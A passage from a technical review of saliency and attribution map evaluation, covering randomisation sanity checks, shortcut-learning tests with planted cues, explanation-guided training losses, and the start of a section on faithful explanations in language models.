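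Methods that multiply the gradient by the input can also produce similar maps for unrelated networks. Suppose 80% of a picture's pixels are black, with a value of zero. Gradient × input gives all of them a score of zero, whatever the network computes. Even if two networks have unrelated gradients, the rank correlation between their maps is about 0.98 with absolute values and about zero with signed values. This explains how integrated gradients could pass on one measure and fail on another.

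*GNN-VIEW* (2026) addresses this in a study of a weather-forecasting network. Using five random seeds, it correlates the trained network's maps with those of random networks, and correlates both with the input. If the two kinds of map agree only because both resemble the input, the correlations with the input will show it.

### When the task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, and many ImageNet photographs show one centred object. A random network may respond mostly to the digit or object, as a trained network does. Its map would then resemble the trained network's map even if the attribution method worked perfectly.

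They therefore designed tasks in which training should change the map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they put two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. With both guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient, maps of a random network marked both pictures, while maps of the trained network marked only the espresso.

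Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to training. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and did not test whether the method would detect a change confined to the last few layers. They conclude that the sanity check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both pass on a suitable task.

### Noise and the order of the layers

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) started from a conflict between two tests of guided backpropagation. It does badly on the weight test, but it clearly beat the input gradient and integrated gradients when the researchers replaced the highest-ranked patches of a picture with blurred copies and measured the fall in the model's confidence.

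One cause is that the similarity measures favour noise. SSIM multiplies a factor for average brightness, which is at most 1, by a factor for pattern. For two patches $A$ and $B$ and a small constant $c$, the pattern factor is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+c}.$$

If each map consists of fresh random numbers, the covariance and the SSIM are both about zero, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage.

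The other cause is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a lake's smooth surface, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful map must give it a low score before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a layer has equal numbers of strong and weak activations, and the strong ones are at least five times as large. If random weights give the strong ones a positive total, the weak ones' total has at most about a 6% chance of exceeding it.

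Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the raw scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so it was correct that the maps barely changed. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank methods.

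The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure and on which layers are randomised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomises the last three layers of a VGG-16. For one method, the maps before and after have a rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG similarity of 0.99, but an SSIM of only 0.45 to 0.56. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), randomising only the fourth layer leaves a correlation of 0.92. The correlation is 0.02 when the layers are randomised from the top down to the fourth, and −0.18 when they are randomised from the bottom up to it.

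*FedXCrop* (2026) applies the weight test to a classifier of crop diseases, using 40 images. When only the final classifier was randomised, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. When the whole network was randomised, it was 0.18 for Grad-CAM and 0.26 for SmoothGrad. The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test. If Binder and colleagues are right, the 0.75 is weak evidence for this, because the lower layers kept their learned weights. The two methods also differ much less when the whole network is randomised.

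### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023) and examined them further in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). The first repair randomises from the input layer upwards and averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. Averaging out the noise in the maps made gradient-based methods score worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while guided backpropagation's score hardly changed.

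The second repair doesn't compare maps with each other. It measures how much more complex they become when the whole network is random. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map of the random network, the score is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},\qquad \xi(e)=-\sum_b p_b\log p_b ,$$

where $p_b$ is the share of pixels whose attribution falls in bin $b$ of a histogram. The entropy $\xi$ is low when most pixels have similar values. A higher score is better.

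Under this test, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient-based methods, the reverse of the original result. Random maps scored lower than under the original test, but they still slightly outscored Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings. Hedström and colleagues also rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test did not score highest in any of 16 settings, but no version scored above 0.74.

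Both kinds of test are biased when retraining makes maps smoother without making them more faithful. Under the original test, the retrained network may look worse, because smooth maps tend to stay more similar after randomisation than noisy ones. Under the entropy test, it will look better. If retraining lowers the original map's entropy from 3.0 to 2.0 while the random network's stays at 3.3, the score rises from 0.10 to 0.65. A change in either score is therefore poor evidence about whether retraining improved faithfulness.

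### A pass can be wrong, and so can a fail

An attribution method that always reverses the faithful ranking gets the same result as the faithful method when the weights or the labels are randomised, because reversing two rankings leaves the correlation between them unchanged. Yet in the meadow picture, the reversed method ranks the sky first and the grass last, and its insertion score is far worse than that of a random order.

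In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained a separate network, a masker, to mark the regions that a classifier needs. They trained one version against a fixed classifier and another against a pool of classifier copies that had themselves trained on masked images. The pool version is meant to find regions that any classifier could use, and Phang and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for explaining a specific one. Its maps still passed both randomisation tests.

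Passing is thus not sufficient for faithfulness. Passing the weight test is necessary only if randomisation changes what the network relies on, although *GeoXplain* (2026), which applies the test to a weather model, takes the common view that a faithful map must pass. In the ResNet-34 with one random layer, the faithful map was the one that hardly changed. Even complete randomisation can leave part of a faithful map unchanged. If blanking a pixel means making it black, blanking the already black background of an MNIST digit has no effect on any network, so a faithful map gives that background zero in both trained and random networks.

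A faithful map must change when the network's reliance on the patches changes. To check this, a researcher can cover each patch in both the trained and the randomised network and record how the output changes. An unchanged map is a failure only if these effects differ between the two networks.

### Randomising the retrained network

In a before-and-after comparison, the useful quantity is how tidy the maps remain, more than how similar they are. The following adaptation compares the original network $f_0$ with the retrained network $f_1$:

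1. Give the top layer of both networks the same random weights, then continue downwards layer by layer.
2. At each step, compute maps for the same images and classes, and measure their total variation.
3. Repeat with several sets of random weights.

If $f_0$ and $f_1$ have the same architecture, randomising every layer turns them into the same network, with identical maps. The final step therefore can't explain a difference between them, but it shows how tidy maps are when the network has learned nothing. The intermediate steps are more informative, as in these invented figures for total variation, where lower is tidier:

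| Layers randomised | $f_0$ | $f_1$, first case | $f_1$, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Final layer | 1.04 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Upper half | 1.10 | 0.66 | 1.08 |
| All | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

If the maps stay tidy when the upper layers are randomised, the tidiness comes from the lower layers and not from how the network combines its features into a decision. The change in the lower layers could be superficial, for example if they only have smoother gradients, or real, if they have learned to ignore the background. Altering the background and checking whether the lower layers' outputs change would distinguish these possibilities.

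In the second case, the tidiness depends on the final layer. Retraining may have changed which features the network uses, but it could also have produced this pattern by adding the same function to every raw score, since that change can be made in the final layer. Explaining the difference between two raw scores rules out the added function as the cause.

A constant map has a total variation of zero, so it would count as perfectly tidy. *GeoXplain* found that the maps of several methods became almost constant when the whole network was random. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), LIME and SHAP maps were constant for a random ResNet-50, because its output no longer depended on which regions were visible. Constant maps should be excluded, and the others rescaled so that faint maps don't look tidier than strong ones.

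No published study seems to have run this comparison in full, but *qZACH-ViT* (2026) comes close. It randomises the weights of an image Transformer trained with an objective meant to stabilise its attributions. The rank correlation between the network's built-in maps before and after randomisation was negative, and their top tenths of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map barely depended on the weights.

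Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. The maps (1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they rank the four patches in opposite orders. So the built-in map depended on the learned weights, but its smoothness may not have. The published similarity figures don't show whether it did, because they don't compare the smoothness of the two maps or include a network trained without the objective.

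Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) measured faithfulness scores instead of similarity during randomisation. They had replaced some layers of image classifiers with newly trained ones that gave smoother maps, without using an attribution loss. As they randomised more of a ResNet-34, its insertion and deletion scores generally got worse. Maps from the fully randomised network still did slightly better on deletion than random noise. Part of a good deletion score can therefore come from the architecture and the picture, which makes maps from a random network a stricter baseline than a random order of pixels.

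### Retraining on permuted labels

The label test can show whether the explanation loss produces tidy maps even when there is nothing general to learn. It requires training two networks on the true labels, one with the explanation loss and one without, and another two in the same way on permuted labels. All four should start from the same untrained weights rather than from $f_0$, because $f_0$ has already learned useful features from the true labels.

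In the brain-scan experiment by Akter and colleagues, the consistency loss raised the share of the map's weight inside the tumour by about seven percentage points. Someone could repeat the experiment with the tumour types shuffled between scans. If the share rose by a similar amount, the loss, the architecture and the scans would be enough to produce the gain, without any relation between the tumour and its type. If the loss did not change the share, the original gain would depend on the true labels.

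Saliency guided training would be another good candidate for the label randomisation test. Its KL term doesn't use the labels, so it can push gradients towards zero even when the labels are permuted. But masking half the pixels may make random labels harder to memorise. The networks trained with and without the method should therefore reach the same training accuracy as each other on permuted labels, and likewise on true labels. Otherwise a difference in the maps may only reflect how well each network fit its training labels.

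No study seems to have run this version either. The label test by Phang and colleagues comes closest, because one of their maskers was trained against classifiers that had seen masked images. That masker's maps for a classifier trained on true labels and for one trained on shuffled labels had a rank correlation of 0.13 and an SSIM of 0.02, but a HOG similarity of 0.52. The maps clearly changed, but we can't tell from these figures whether they became less tidy, since two equally compact maps can mark different places.

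If a network trained on permuted labels produces equally tidy maps, those maps could still be faithful. A network that memorises scans may recognise each one by the tumour's distinctive shape. To check, the researcher can cover the tumour in the training scans and measure how far confidence in the memorised label falls, compared with covering other areas of the same size. If it falls much further for the tumour, a map that highlights the tumour correctly shows what the network uses, even though the network has learned nothing about tumour types.

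## Tests on data where the true evidence is known

Covering part of a scan shows whether a network uses that part, but on real scans nobody knows in advance everything that predicts the label. Researchers can avoid this problem by building their own data with a planted shortcut, such as a coloured square that matches the label in most training images. They then know which part of each image belongs to the task and which part is the shortcut, and can use the network's answers to measure how much it relies on each, without an attribution map.

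### Measuring reliance from answers alone

A tester can show the network only the object or only the shortcut, with everything else blank, and compare the two accuracies. A tester can also leave the images complete and break the correlation between the shortcut and the label at test time. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), some training images of dogs have a coloured square in the corner, and the test adds the same square to images of ships. As the share of training dogs with the square rises, the network misclassifies more of these ships and more dogs without the square.

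Breaking the correlation avoids blank areas, and a simple model turns the resulting accuracies into a rough measure of reliance. Suppose there are ten classes, and the shortcut matches the label in a share $p$ of the ordinary test images but only a tenth of the shifted ones, where it is random. Suppose also that the network follows the shortcut on a share $r$ of images and otherwise uses the object, with accuracy $a$. Then

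$$\text{ordinary}=rp+(1-r)a,\qquad \text{shifted}=0.1r+(1-r)a,\qquad r=\frac{\text{ordinary}-\text{shifted}}{p-0.1}.$$

With $p=0.95$ and $a=0.80$, lowering $r$ from 40% to 20% raises shifted accuracy from 52% to 66%. It also lowers ordinary accuracy from 86% to 83%, because on ordinary data the shortcut is right more often than the object-based answers are. So some loss of ordinary accuracy is normal when retraining weakens a shortcut.

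In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) used Waterbirds-100, a dataset whose training images show every land bird on land and every waterbird on water. The test images also include waterbirds on land, where the bird and the background suggest different labels. Without guidance, the network's prediction matched the bird in 43.4% of these images. That share rose to 56.1% when the researchers added a loss that rewards attribution inside a box around the bird, using boxes for only 1% of the training images.

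They also ran the experiment in reverse, training the network to name the background and rewarding attribution outside the box. Bird and background always agree in the training images, so the labels divide the images the same way for both tasks, and only the marked region distinguishes one task from the other. The network named the background correctly in 62.8% of the images of waterbirds on land, so its answer matched the bird in only 37.2%. The same kind of loss moved the network's answers in opposite directions depending on which region was marked, which is good evidence that human targets can change what a network relies on.

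### Clothing on photographs

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares several ways of using human-style targets on three kinds of shortcut. The images show an item of clothing at a random position, size and angle on a photograph from CIFAR-10, and the network has to name the item. The shortcut is a coloured square in the upper-left corner, the type of photograph in the background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matches the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and a clean version of the data has no shortcut.

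They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 that had already learned from ImageNet. The target was the exact outline of the clothing. They tested the four losses from VisFIS separately:

| Loss | What it rewards |
|---|---|
| Object-only | the right answer when the clothing appears on a plain background of the average colour |
| Uncertainty | equal confidence in all ten classes when a circle hides the clothing |
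| Outside penalty | little attribution outside the clothing |
| Alignment | an attribution map that resembles the outline |

The first two losses use the outline to alter training images. Only the last two act on the attribution map, which they compute from input gradients.

To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues defined foreground preference as the accuracy on images that show only the object minus the accuracy on images that show only the shortcut:

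$$\Phi=A_{\text{object}}-A_{\text{shortcut}} .$$

A network that scores 40% on clothing alone and 90% on the coloured square alone has a foreground preference of −50 points. Both accuracies need reporting, because the preference can rise even when the network gets worse at recognising clothing. For example, if object-only accuracy falls from 70% to 60% and shortcut-only accuracy falls from 50% to 20%, the preference doubles from 20 to 40 points.

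The shortcuts worked as intended. Without guidance, stronger correlations raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy on images with random shortcuts. The ResNet18 did better on the square alone than on the clothing alone even when the square matched only half of the training labels. These are the main ResNet18 results for the different losses:

| Measure | Object-only loss | Outside penalty and alignment |
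|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with random shortcuts | up to 4.8 points higher on average | at most 1.6 points higher on average |
| Foreground preference | clear rise for squares and strong background shortcuts | smaller, less consistent changes |
| Share of attribution on the clothing | modest rise | up to 14 points higher on average |
| Faithfulness when pixels are removed | often lower | mixed, with some gains for gradient-based maps |

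The losses that improved the maps most were therefore not the ones that improved behaviour most. The object-only loss helped when a mask could separate the clothing from the shortcut, but much less with the tint, which also covers the clothing. The uncertainty loss rarely improved accuracy, and where it reduced shortcut-only accuracy, object-only accuracy often fell too. Combining all four losses did not reliably keep the best individual effects. On clean data, no loss made a noteworthy difference. The ViT-B/16 results led to the same conclusions, although that network started with higher accuracy and had less room to improve.

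Dembinsky and colleagues checked the maps with six attribution methods. Maps from the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients shifted towards the clothing in similar ways, while those from occlusion, LIME and SHAP shifted less, and less consistently. Here the results from the held-out methods could be compared with a measure of the model's behaviour, and their weaker response is consistent with the small gains in accuracy.

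The foreground preference measure favours the object-only loss because that loss trains the network on clothing against a plain background, the same kind of image used in the object-only test. Part of the rise in foreground preference may therefore come from training on such images. Accuracy with random shortcuts doesn't have this problem because it is measured on complete images.

### Why faithfulness fell where behaviour improved

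The faithfulness measure was the decaying degradation score (DDS). It removes pixels in two orders, 5% at a time, and checks after each step whether the network still gives its original answer:

$$\text{DDS}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,(b_i-t_i),\qquad w_i=\Big(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3 .$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $t_i$ is 1 if the answer stays the same after $i$ steps of removing the highest-ranked pixels first, and 0 if it doesn't. The term $b_i$ is defined the same way, but with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first. The weight $w_i$ is 1 at the first step and then shrinks quickly, so the early steps count most. A higher score is better.

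A low DDS doesn't mean that a network uses the wrong evidence. If a network relies on the coloured square and its map marks the square, the map is faithful and the score is high. Retraining can then move the map further than it moves the network, as in these invented figures:

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence lost without the square | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Confidence lost without the clothing | 0.20 | 0.40 |
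| Map's weight on the square | 75% | 10% |
| Map's weight on the clothing | 25% | 90% |

The network now relies less on the shortcut and more on the clothing, which is an improvement. But the old map had the order of the two right, while the new map ranks the square far below the clothing even though the square still matters slightly more.

Dembinsky and colleagues give this explanation for the combined loss on images where the square matched the label 95% of the time. Foreground preference, the map's weight on the clothing and accuracy with random shortcuts all rose, while DDS fell across the attribution methods.

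The explanation fits the object-only loss less well, because that loss does not directly constrain the attribution map. Yet when backgrounds matched 95% of labels, the object-only loss improved accuracy and foreground preference while DDS fell for all six attribution methods. Robustness to masking could have contributed to the fall, because the training images for this loss have large areas filled with the average colour, and the main version of DDS removes pixels by filling them with that colour.

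The weighting in DDS makes this effect large. Suppose a network changes its answer at step 2 when it loses the highest-ranked pixels first, and at step 16 when it loses the lowest-ranked first. With 20 steps, its DDS is 4.48. A more robust network changes its answer at steps 6 and 20 instead. The gap is still 14 steps, but the score drops to 1.80. Dembinsky and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they added random noise to pixels instead of replacing them, so familiarity with the plain fill probably doesn't fully explain the effect. Testing the old and new maps on both networks, known as the crossed design, would help to show whether a lower score comes from a worse map or a more robust network.

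### How the choice of λ decides the winner

All these results depend on the weight $\lambda$ given to each loss. Dembinsky and colleagues tried five values between 0.05 and 1. For each loss and dataset, they kept the value with the highest accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts and reported that same accuracy as the gain.

Choosing the best of five results makes the gain look larger than it is. Each result is the median of five networks trained with the same value of $\lambda$. If single networks differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, these medians would have a standard deviation of about 1.1. The best of five medians would then beat ordinary training by about 1.2 points on average, even if no value of $\lambda$ had any effect. Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this bias, because the best value is chosen separately for each dataset. The standard deviation of 2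 points is an assumption, but the calculation shows that a gain of 1.6 points could be mostly due to selection. The gain of 4.8 points is much harder to explain this way.

Selection can also change which method wins. In this invented example, each method has two possible settings:

| Training | λ | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Map's weight on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
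| Object-only loss | 0.1 | 95% | 61% | 31% |
| Object-only loss | 1 | 91% | 67% | 34% |
| Alignment loss | 0.1 | 96% | 62% | 40% |
| Alignment loss | 1 | 93% | 58% | 55% |

If a researcher picks $\lambda$ by ordinary accuracy, the best value is 0.1 for both methods, and alignment is slightly more accurate than the object-only loss with random shortcuts, at 62% against 61%. If the researcher picks $\lambda$ by accuracy with random shortcuts, the object-only loss is more accurate, at 67% against 62%. Picking $\lambda$ by the map's weight on the object selects the alignment network with the most impressive map, but that network has the lowest accuracy with random shortcuts.

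How settings were chosen may also explain why two studies disagree. Ying and colleagues chose their settings on data like the training data, and the alignment loss was their best single loss. It raised accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies by 4.8 points, compared with 4.1 for training on the important objects alone. Dembinsky and colleagues chose theirs by accuracy on the shifted data and found that the loss using only the important objects did clearly better. The studies also used different data and networks, so the choice of settings is only one possible reason.

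*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) lists results that show how much using group labels to choose a method's settings can affect its accuracy. The task is to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and networks most often get blond men wrong. A method called Just Train Twice reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group when its developers could use group labels to choose the settings, but only 40.6% when they couldn't. The paper's own method reached 78.0% without the labels, so which method scores higher depends on whether Just Train Twice had them.

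Which loss performs best also depends on the map metric. Rao and colleagues found that a loss on the share of attribution inside the box did best on that share, while a loss that pushes the map to fill the whole box did best on overlap with the box. They therefore trained each configuration with three values of $\lambda$ and reported every network that no other network of the same configuration beat on all measures.

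For a before-and-after claim, the cleanest procedure is to choose $\lambda$ on one set of images with random shortcuts and report the result on another. If the method is meant for users who can't build such a set, the researcher should choose $\lambda$ by ordinary accuracy instead, since those users will have to do the same.

### Better-placed maps on X-rays

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) gave earlier evidence that a better-placed map need not come with better predictions. Its first experiment used artificial images, and the network had to tell whether each contained one cross or two. A small box in one of the lower corners indicated the right answer in training and the wrong one in the test. Several losses based on outlines of the crosses moved the maps away from the box. In this experiment, however, networks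 with better-placed maps tended to predict better.

This relation disappeared on chest X-rays. In one experiment, the task was to detect pneumonia, and radiologists had drawn boxes around the affected areas. X-rays can pass through the patient from front to back or from back to front, and the two views look different. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one view, while most of those in the test came from the other.

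The table shows averages over ten seeds. AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the network relies on a cue whose link to pneumonia is now reversed. Overlap is the area shared by the map and the box, divided by the total area covered by either one.

| Training | AUC | Overlap, input gradient | Overlap, occlusion |
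|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty from *Right for the Right Reasons* | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

GradMask penalises gradients outside the boxes. It produced the best-placed maps, but its predictions were no better than guessing. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the boxes and penalises any resulting change in the network's internal features. It gave the best predictions, although its maps overlapped less with the boxes than the maps from ordinary training did.

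A second experiment on enlarged hearts had less extreme results. ActDiff raised overlap from 0.40 to 0.62 and AUC from 0.70 to 0.73. But training on images with the outside shuffled gave the highest AUC, 0.77, with an overlap of 0.38. When the training data had no correlation between hospital and disease, GradMask still raised overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, while AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

The view of an X-ray affects the whole picture, including the lungs, so no box can separate it from the disease. The tint in the clothing images is a similar shortcut and was also hard to correct with an outline. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets with large shifts, and warn against concluding that map placement never matters. Their overlap scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. The brain-scan study found better localisation without a general gain in faithfulness, and in the X-ray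 tests predictions could remain at chance even when localisation improved.

Ying and colleagues found that, among individual predictions with highly faithful maps, those whose maps agreed best with the human targets were right about 90% of the time, and those whose maps agreed worst were right about 12.5% of the time. When the maps were unfaithful, agreement had essentially no relation to accuracy. The best-placed maps on the pneumonia data may have been unfaithful.

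### When a penalty on the map does change behaviour

In some planted tests, penalties on the map work very well. When Friedrich and colleagues penalised input gradients on a grey square, accuracy rose by almost 20 points. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, report an even larger gain on a similar dataset, Decoy MNIST:

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
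|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 22.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2% | 85.4% |
| Strongest robust version | 97.0% | 94.7% |

The penalty formula differs from the one in the clothing experiment. The gradient penalty in Ghitu and colleagues' comparison depends on the absolute size of the gradient on the shortcut. Dembinsky and colleagues first rescale the map to a fixed total, so their penalty depends only on the share outside the object. If the gradient totals 2 on the square and 2 on the clothing, the share outside the clothing is 50%. Raising the total on the clothing to 18 reduces that share to 10%, although the network is as sensitive to the square as before. An absolute penalty would not fall in this case. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible reason for the weaker effect.

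Even an absolute penalty can miss a feature the model uses, because it measures the gradient only at the training image. Suppose a square of brightness $s$ adds $6s-3s^2$ to the raw score, and $s=1$ in the training image. The gradient there is $6-6s=0$, so the penalty is zero. Yet removing the square, which sets $s$ to 0, lowers the raw score by 3.

Ghitu and colleagues' robust version penalises the largest gradient found when the shortcut region changes by up to a distance $\varepsilon$. In the example, the gradient at $s=0.5$ is 3, so the penalty would now detect the square. If the gradient never exceeds $\delta$ over that distance, the output can't change by more than $\delta\varepsilon$. Limiting the gradients in the map therefore also limits the model's reliance on the region, at least for changes of that size. Computing the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and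 colleagues either sample and search for large gradients or calculate an upper bound.

A small gradient on the shortcut doesn't guarantee that a network uses the right evidence. On photographs of skin lesions, the ordinary gradient penalty raised accuracy on the worst group from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to both the lesion and the shortcut.

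### What planted shortcuts miss

A test with a planted shortcut covers only the shortcut the researcher chose. In *Salient ImageNet* (2021), where no cues were planted, human workers examined 1,160 internal features of an image classifier and judged 160 to be spurious for the class in question. A retraining method that stops a model relying on a planted coloured square may fail on many such cues, because they can be harder to outline, occur together or lie on the object itself. In the celebrity photographs, for example, the network uses signs of gender to predict hair colour, and both appear on the same head.

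Foreground preference also assumes that nothing outside the object is legitimate evidence. That is true for clothing on random photographs but not for every real task. Grass is weak but genuine evidence for a cow, and a network that ignores it may do worse on ordinary pictures.

Missingness bias can also affect results on object-only and shortcut-only images. Ying and colleagues tested whether measures based on such images predict how well a network will perform under a shift. Across their networks, accuracy on the shifted questions had a correlation of 0.33 with accuracy when only the important objects were visible, compared with 0.86 for ordinary accuracy. Adding object-only accuracy and two related measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the prediction. A rise in foreground preference is therefore most convincing when accuracy with random shortcuts also rises.

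### When the network supplies its own target

The experiments above use targets from people, or outlines that play the same role, but a network that retrains on its own maps faces a different risk from a planted shortcut. In a simplified setting, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that a shortcut can compete with the true signal during training and eventually suppress it. If that happens, retraining the network on its own faithful maps may strengthen the shortcut.

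Suppose a network has two classes, and the raw score of the correct class is higher by 3 because of a coloured square and by 1 because of the object. If the square points to the other class, it contributes −3 instead. The map ranks the square first, so saliency guided training hides the object and penalises the change in output. The network can reduce this penalty by moving all its reliance to the square, so that the contributions become 4 and 0:

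| Confidence in the correct class | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Square only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Object only | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Full image, square points to the wrong class | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Insertion improves because the top-ranked part alone gives higher confidence, and deletion improves because removing that part reduces the network to chance performance. The output on the training image hasn't changed. Only the last row shows the harm, which a researcher would never see on data without a known shortcut.

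A test of retraining on a network's own attribution maps would need networks that start out relying on different evidence. *GridVQA-X* (2026) trains two such models to answer questions about pictures, one made to use the true evidence and the other made to use a planted shortcut. Varying the strength of the shortcut would add cases in between. The researcher would retrain each network on its own maps and repeat the run with random masks. Before and after retraining, they would measure accuracy on images with random shortcuts, images with only the object, and images with only the shortcut.

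With human targets, retraining succeeds if foreground preference rises. With self-generated targets, if the stronger claim is true, it should rise only in networks that already favour the object and fall in those that favour the shortcut. If both changes were larger than those in the random-mask runs, they would confirm that retraining makes a network depend more on the evidence its map marked. The fall would also be a reason not to use the method.

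The same networks could also be used to test whether the maps themselves became more faithful. A faithful map should put more weight on the shortcut in networks that rely on it more. *Hide and Seek* (2026) makes this kind of comparison across eleven shortcut rates, from 0% to 100%. It correlates the attributions that a method gives to real concepts with a measure based on the model's accuracy. The correlation for its own method is 0.85 on one image dataset and 0.82 on another. Computing this correlation before and after retraining would test faithfulness without blanking any pixels.

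MaskTune, by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, gives indirect evidence about the direction of the effect because it uses a network's own maps in the opposite way. It covers the regions that Grad-CAM marks most strongly, then fine-tunes the network on the covered images for one pass, forcing it to find other evidence. With a blue square planted in digit images, MaskTune was more accurate than ordinary training or covering random areas, both on normal digits and on digits where the square pointed to the wrong class. On the celebrity photographs, it raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 78.0% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 91.3%.

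If covering the marked evidence weakens a shortcut, covering everything else may well strengthen it. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues similarly say that methods that use a network's attention to remove supposedly irrelevant areas cannot discard a shortcut that dominates the attention. Their own method instead covers the strongest evidence, whether or not it is a shortcut, so a network that already relied on the object would have to train without it. They expect the method to fail when the shortcut is a slight change to every pixel, such as a faint tint from a particular camera, because there is no region to cover.

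## Testing the claim in language models

Text is already divided into words that a tester can remove, but the remaining sentence usually sounds unnatural. Deleting "hate" from "I hate waking up early" breaks the grammar, and a model's answer may change for that reason alone. Researchers therefore usually replace the word with a mask or placeholder, or set its internal vector to zero. These replacements can also cause missingness bias, just as a grey patch on a photograph can.

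Models that generate text can also generate explanations of which part of the input mattered. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so training a model to explain itself better can change how it produces answers.

### REGEX

An earlier method guided a text classifier through its attention. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, applied it to BERT, a Transformer for text. Their method, REGEX, computes a map with integrated gradients and masks the lowest-ranked words to make a copy $\tilde x$. It then pushes the network's attention towards the map on both versions:

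$$L_{\text{expl}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{att}(x)\,\|\,\text{IG}(x)\big)+D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{att}(\tilde x)\,\|\,\text{IG}(x)\big).$$

For robustness, the full loss also penalises large input gradients and any change in the output caused by small, deliberately chosen perturbations of the word vectors.

Li, He and colleagues measured sufficiency and comprehensiveness on six sets of reviews, rescaled so that higher is better for both, and reported the scores of random rankings for each network. On one set of Amazon reviews, sufficiency rose from 0.17 to 0.58 for integrated gradients, but it also rose from 0.16 to 0.52 for random rankings, so most of the gain came from the network becoming more robust to missing words. Other gains exceeded those for random rankings by more. On sentences from film reviews, for example, comprehensiveness for DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations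 with those for a reference input, was 0.06 above random before retraining and 0.30 above it afterwards.

The attention loss contributed little to REGEX's improvement over ordinary training. DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness on the film-review sentences was 0.25 with ordinary training and 0.52 with REGEX. Removing the attention loss lowered it only to 0.44, while removing the robustness terms lowered it to 0.17, which is worse than ordinary training.

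REGEX also made attribution maps more similar across networks trained from different random seeds. The overlap between the top-ranked quarter of words in each map (words in both sets divided by words in either) averaged 0.49, compared with 0.36 for ordinary training. Overlap with a network whose final layers were still random was about 0.20 for both training methods, close to the 0.14 expected by chance. So the maps depend on training, but agreement between seeds doesn't show that they are faithful.

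### Training a model to name its most influential word

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka trained the explanations that a model writes. They found the influential word by occlusion, replacing each word of a text in turn with a placeholder. The word whose removal most lowered the original model's confidence in its answer became the target, in one of three styles:

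- attribution: the model names the word ("hate")
- redaction: the model repeats the text with that word blacked out
- counterfactual: the model changes a word so that its own answer should change ("I love waking up early").

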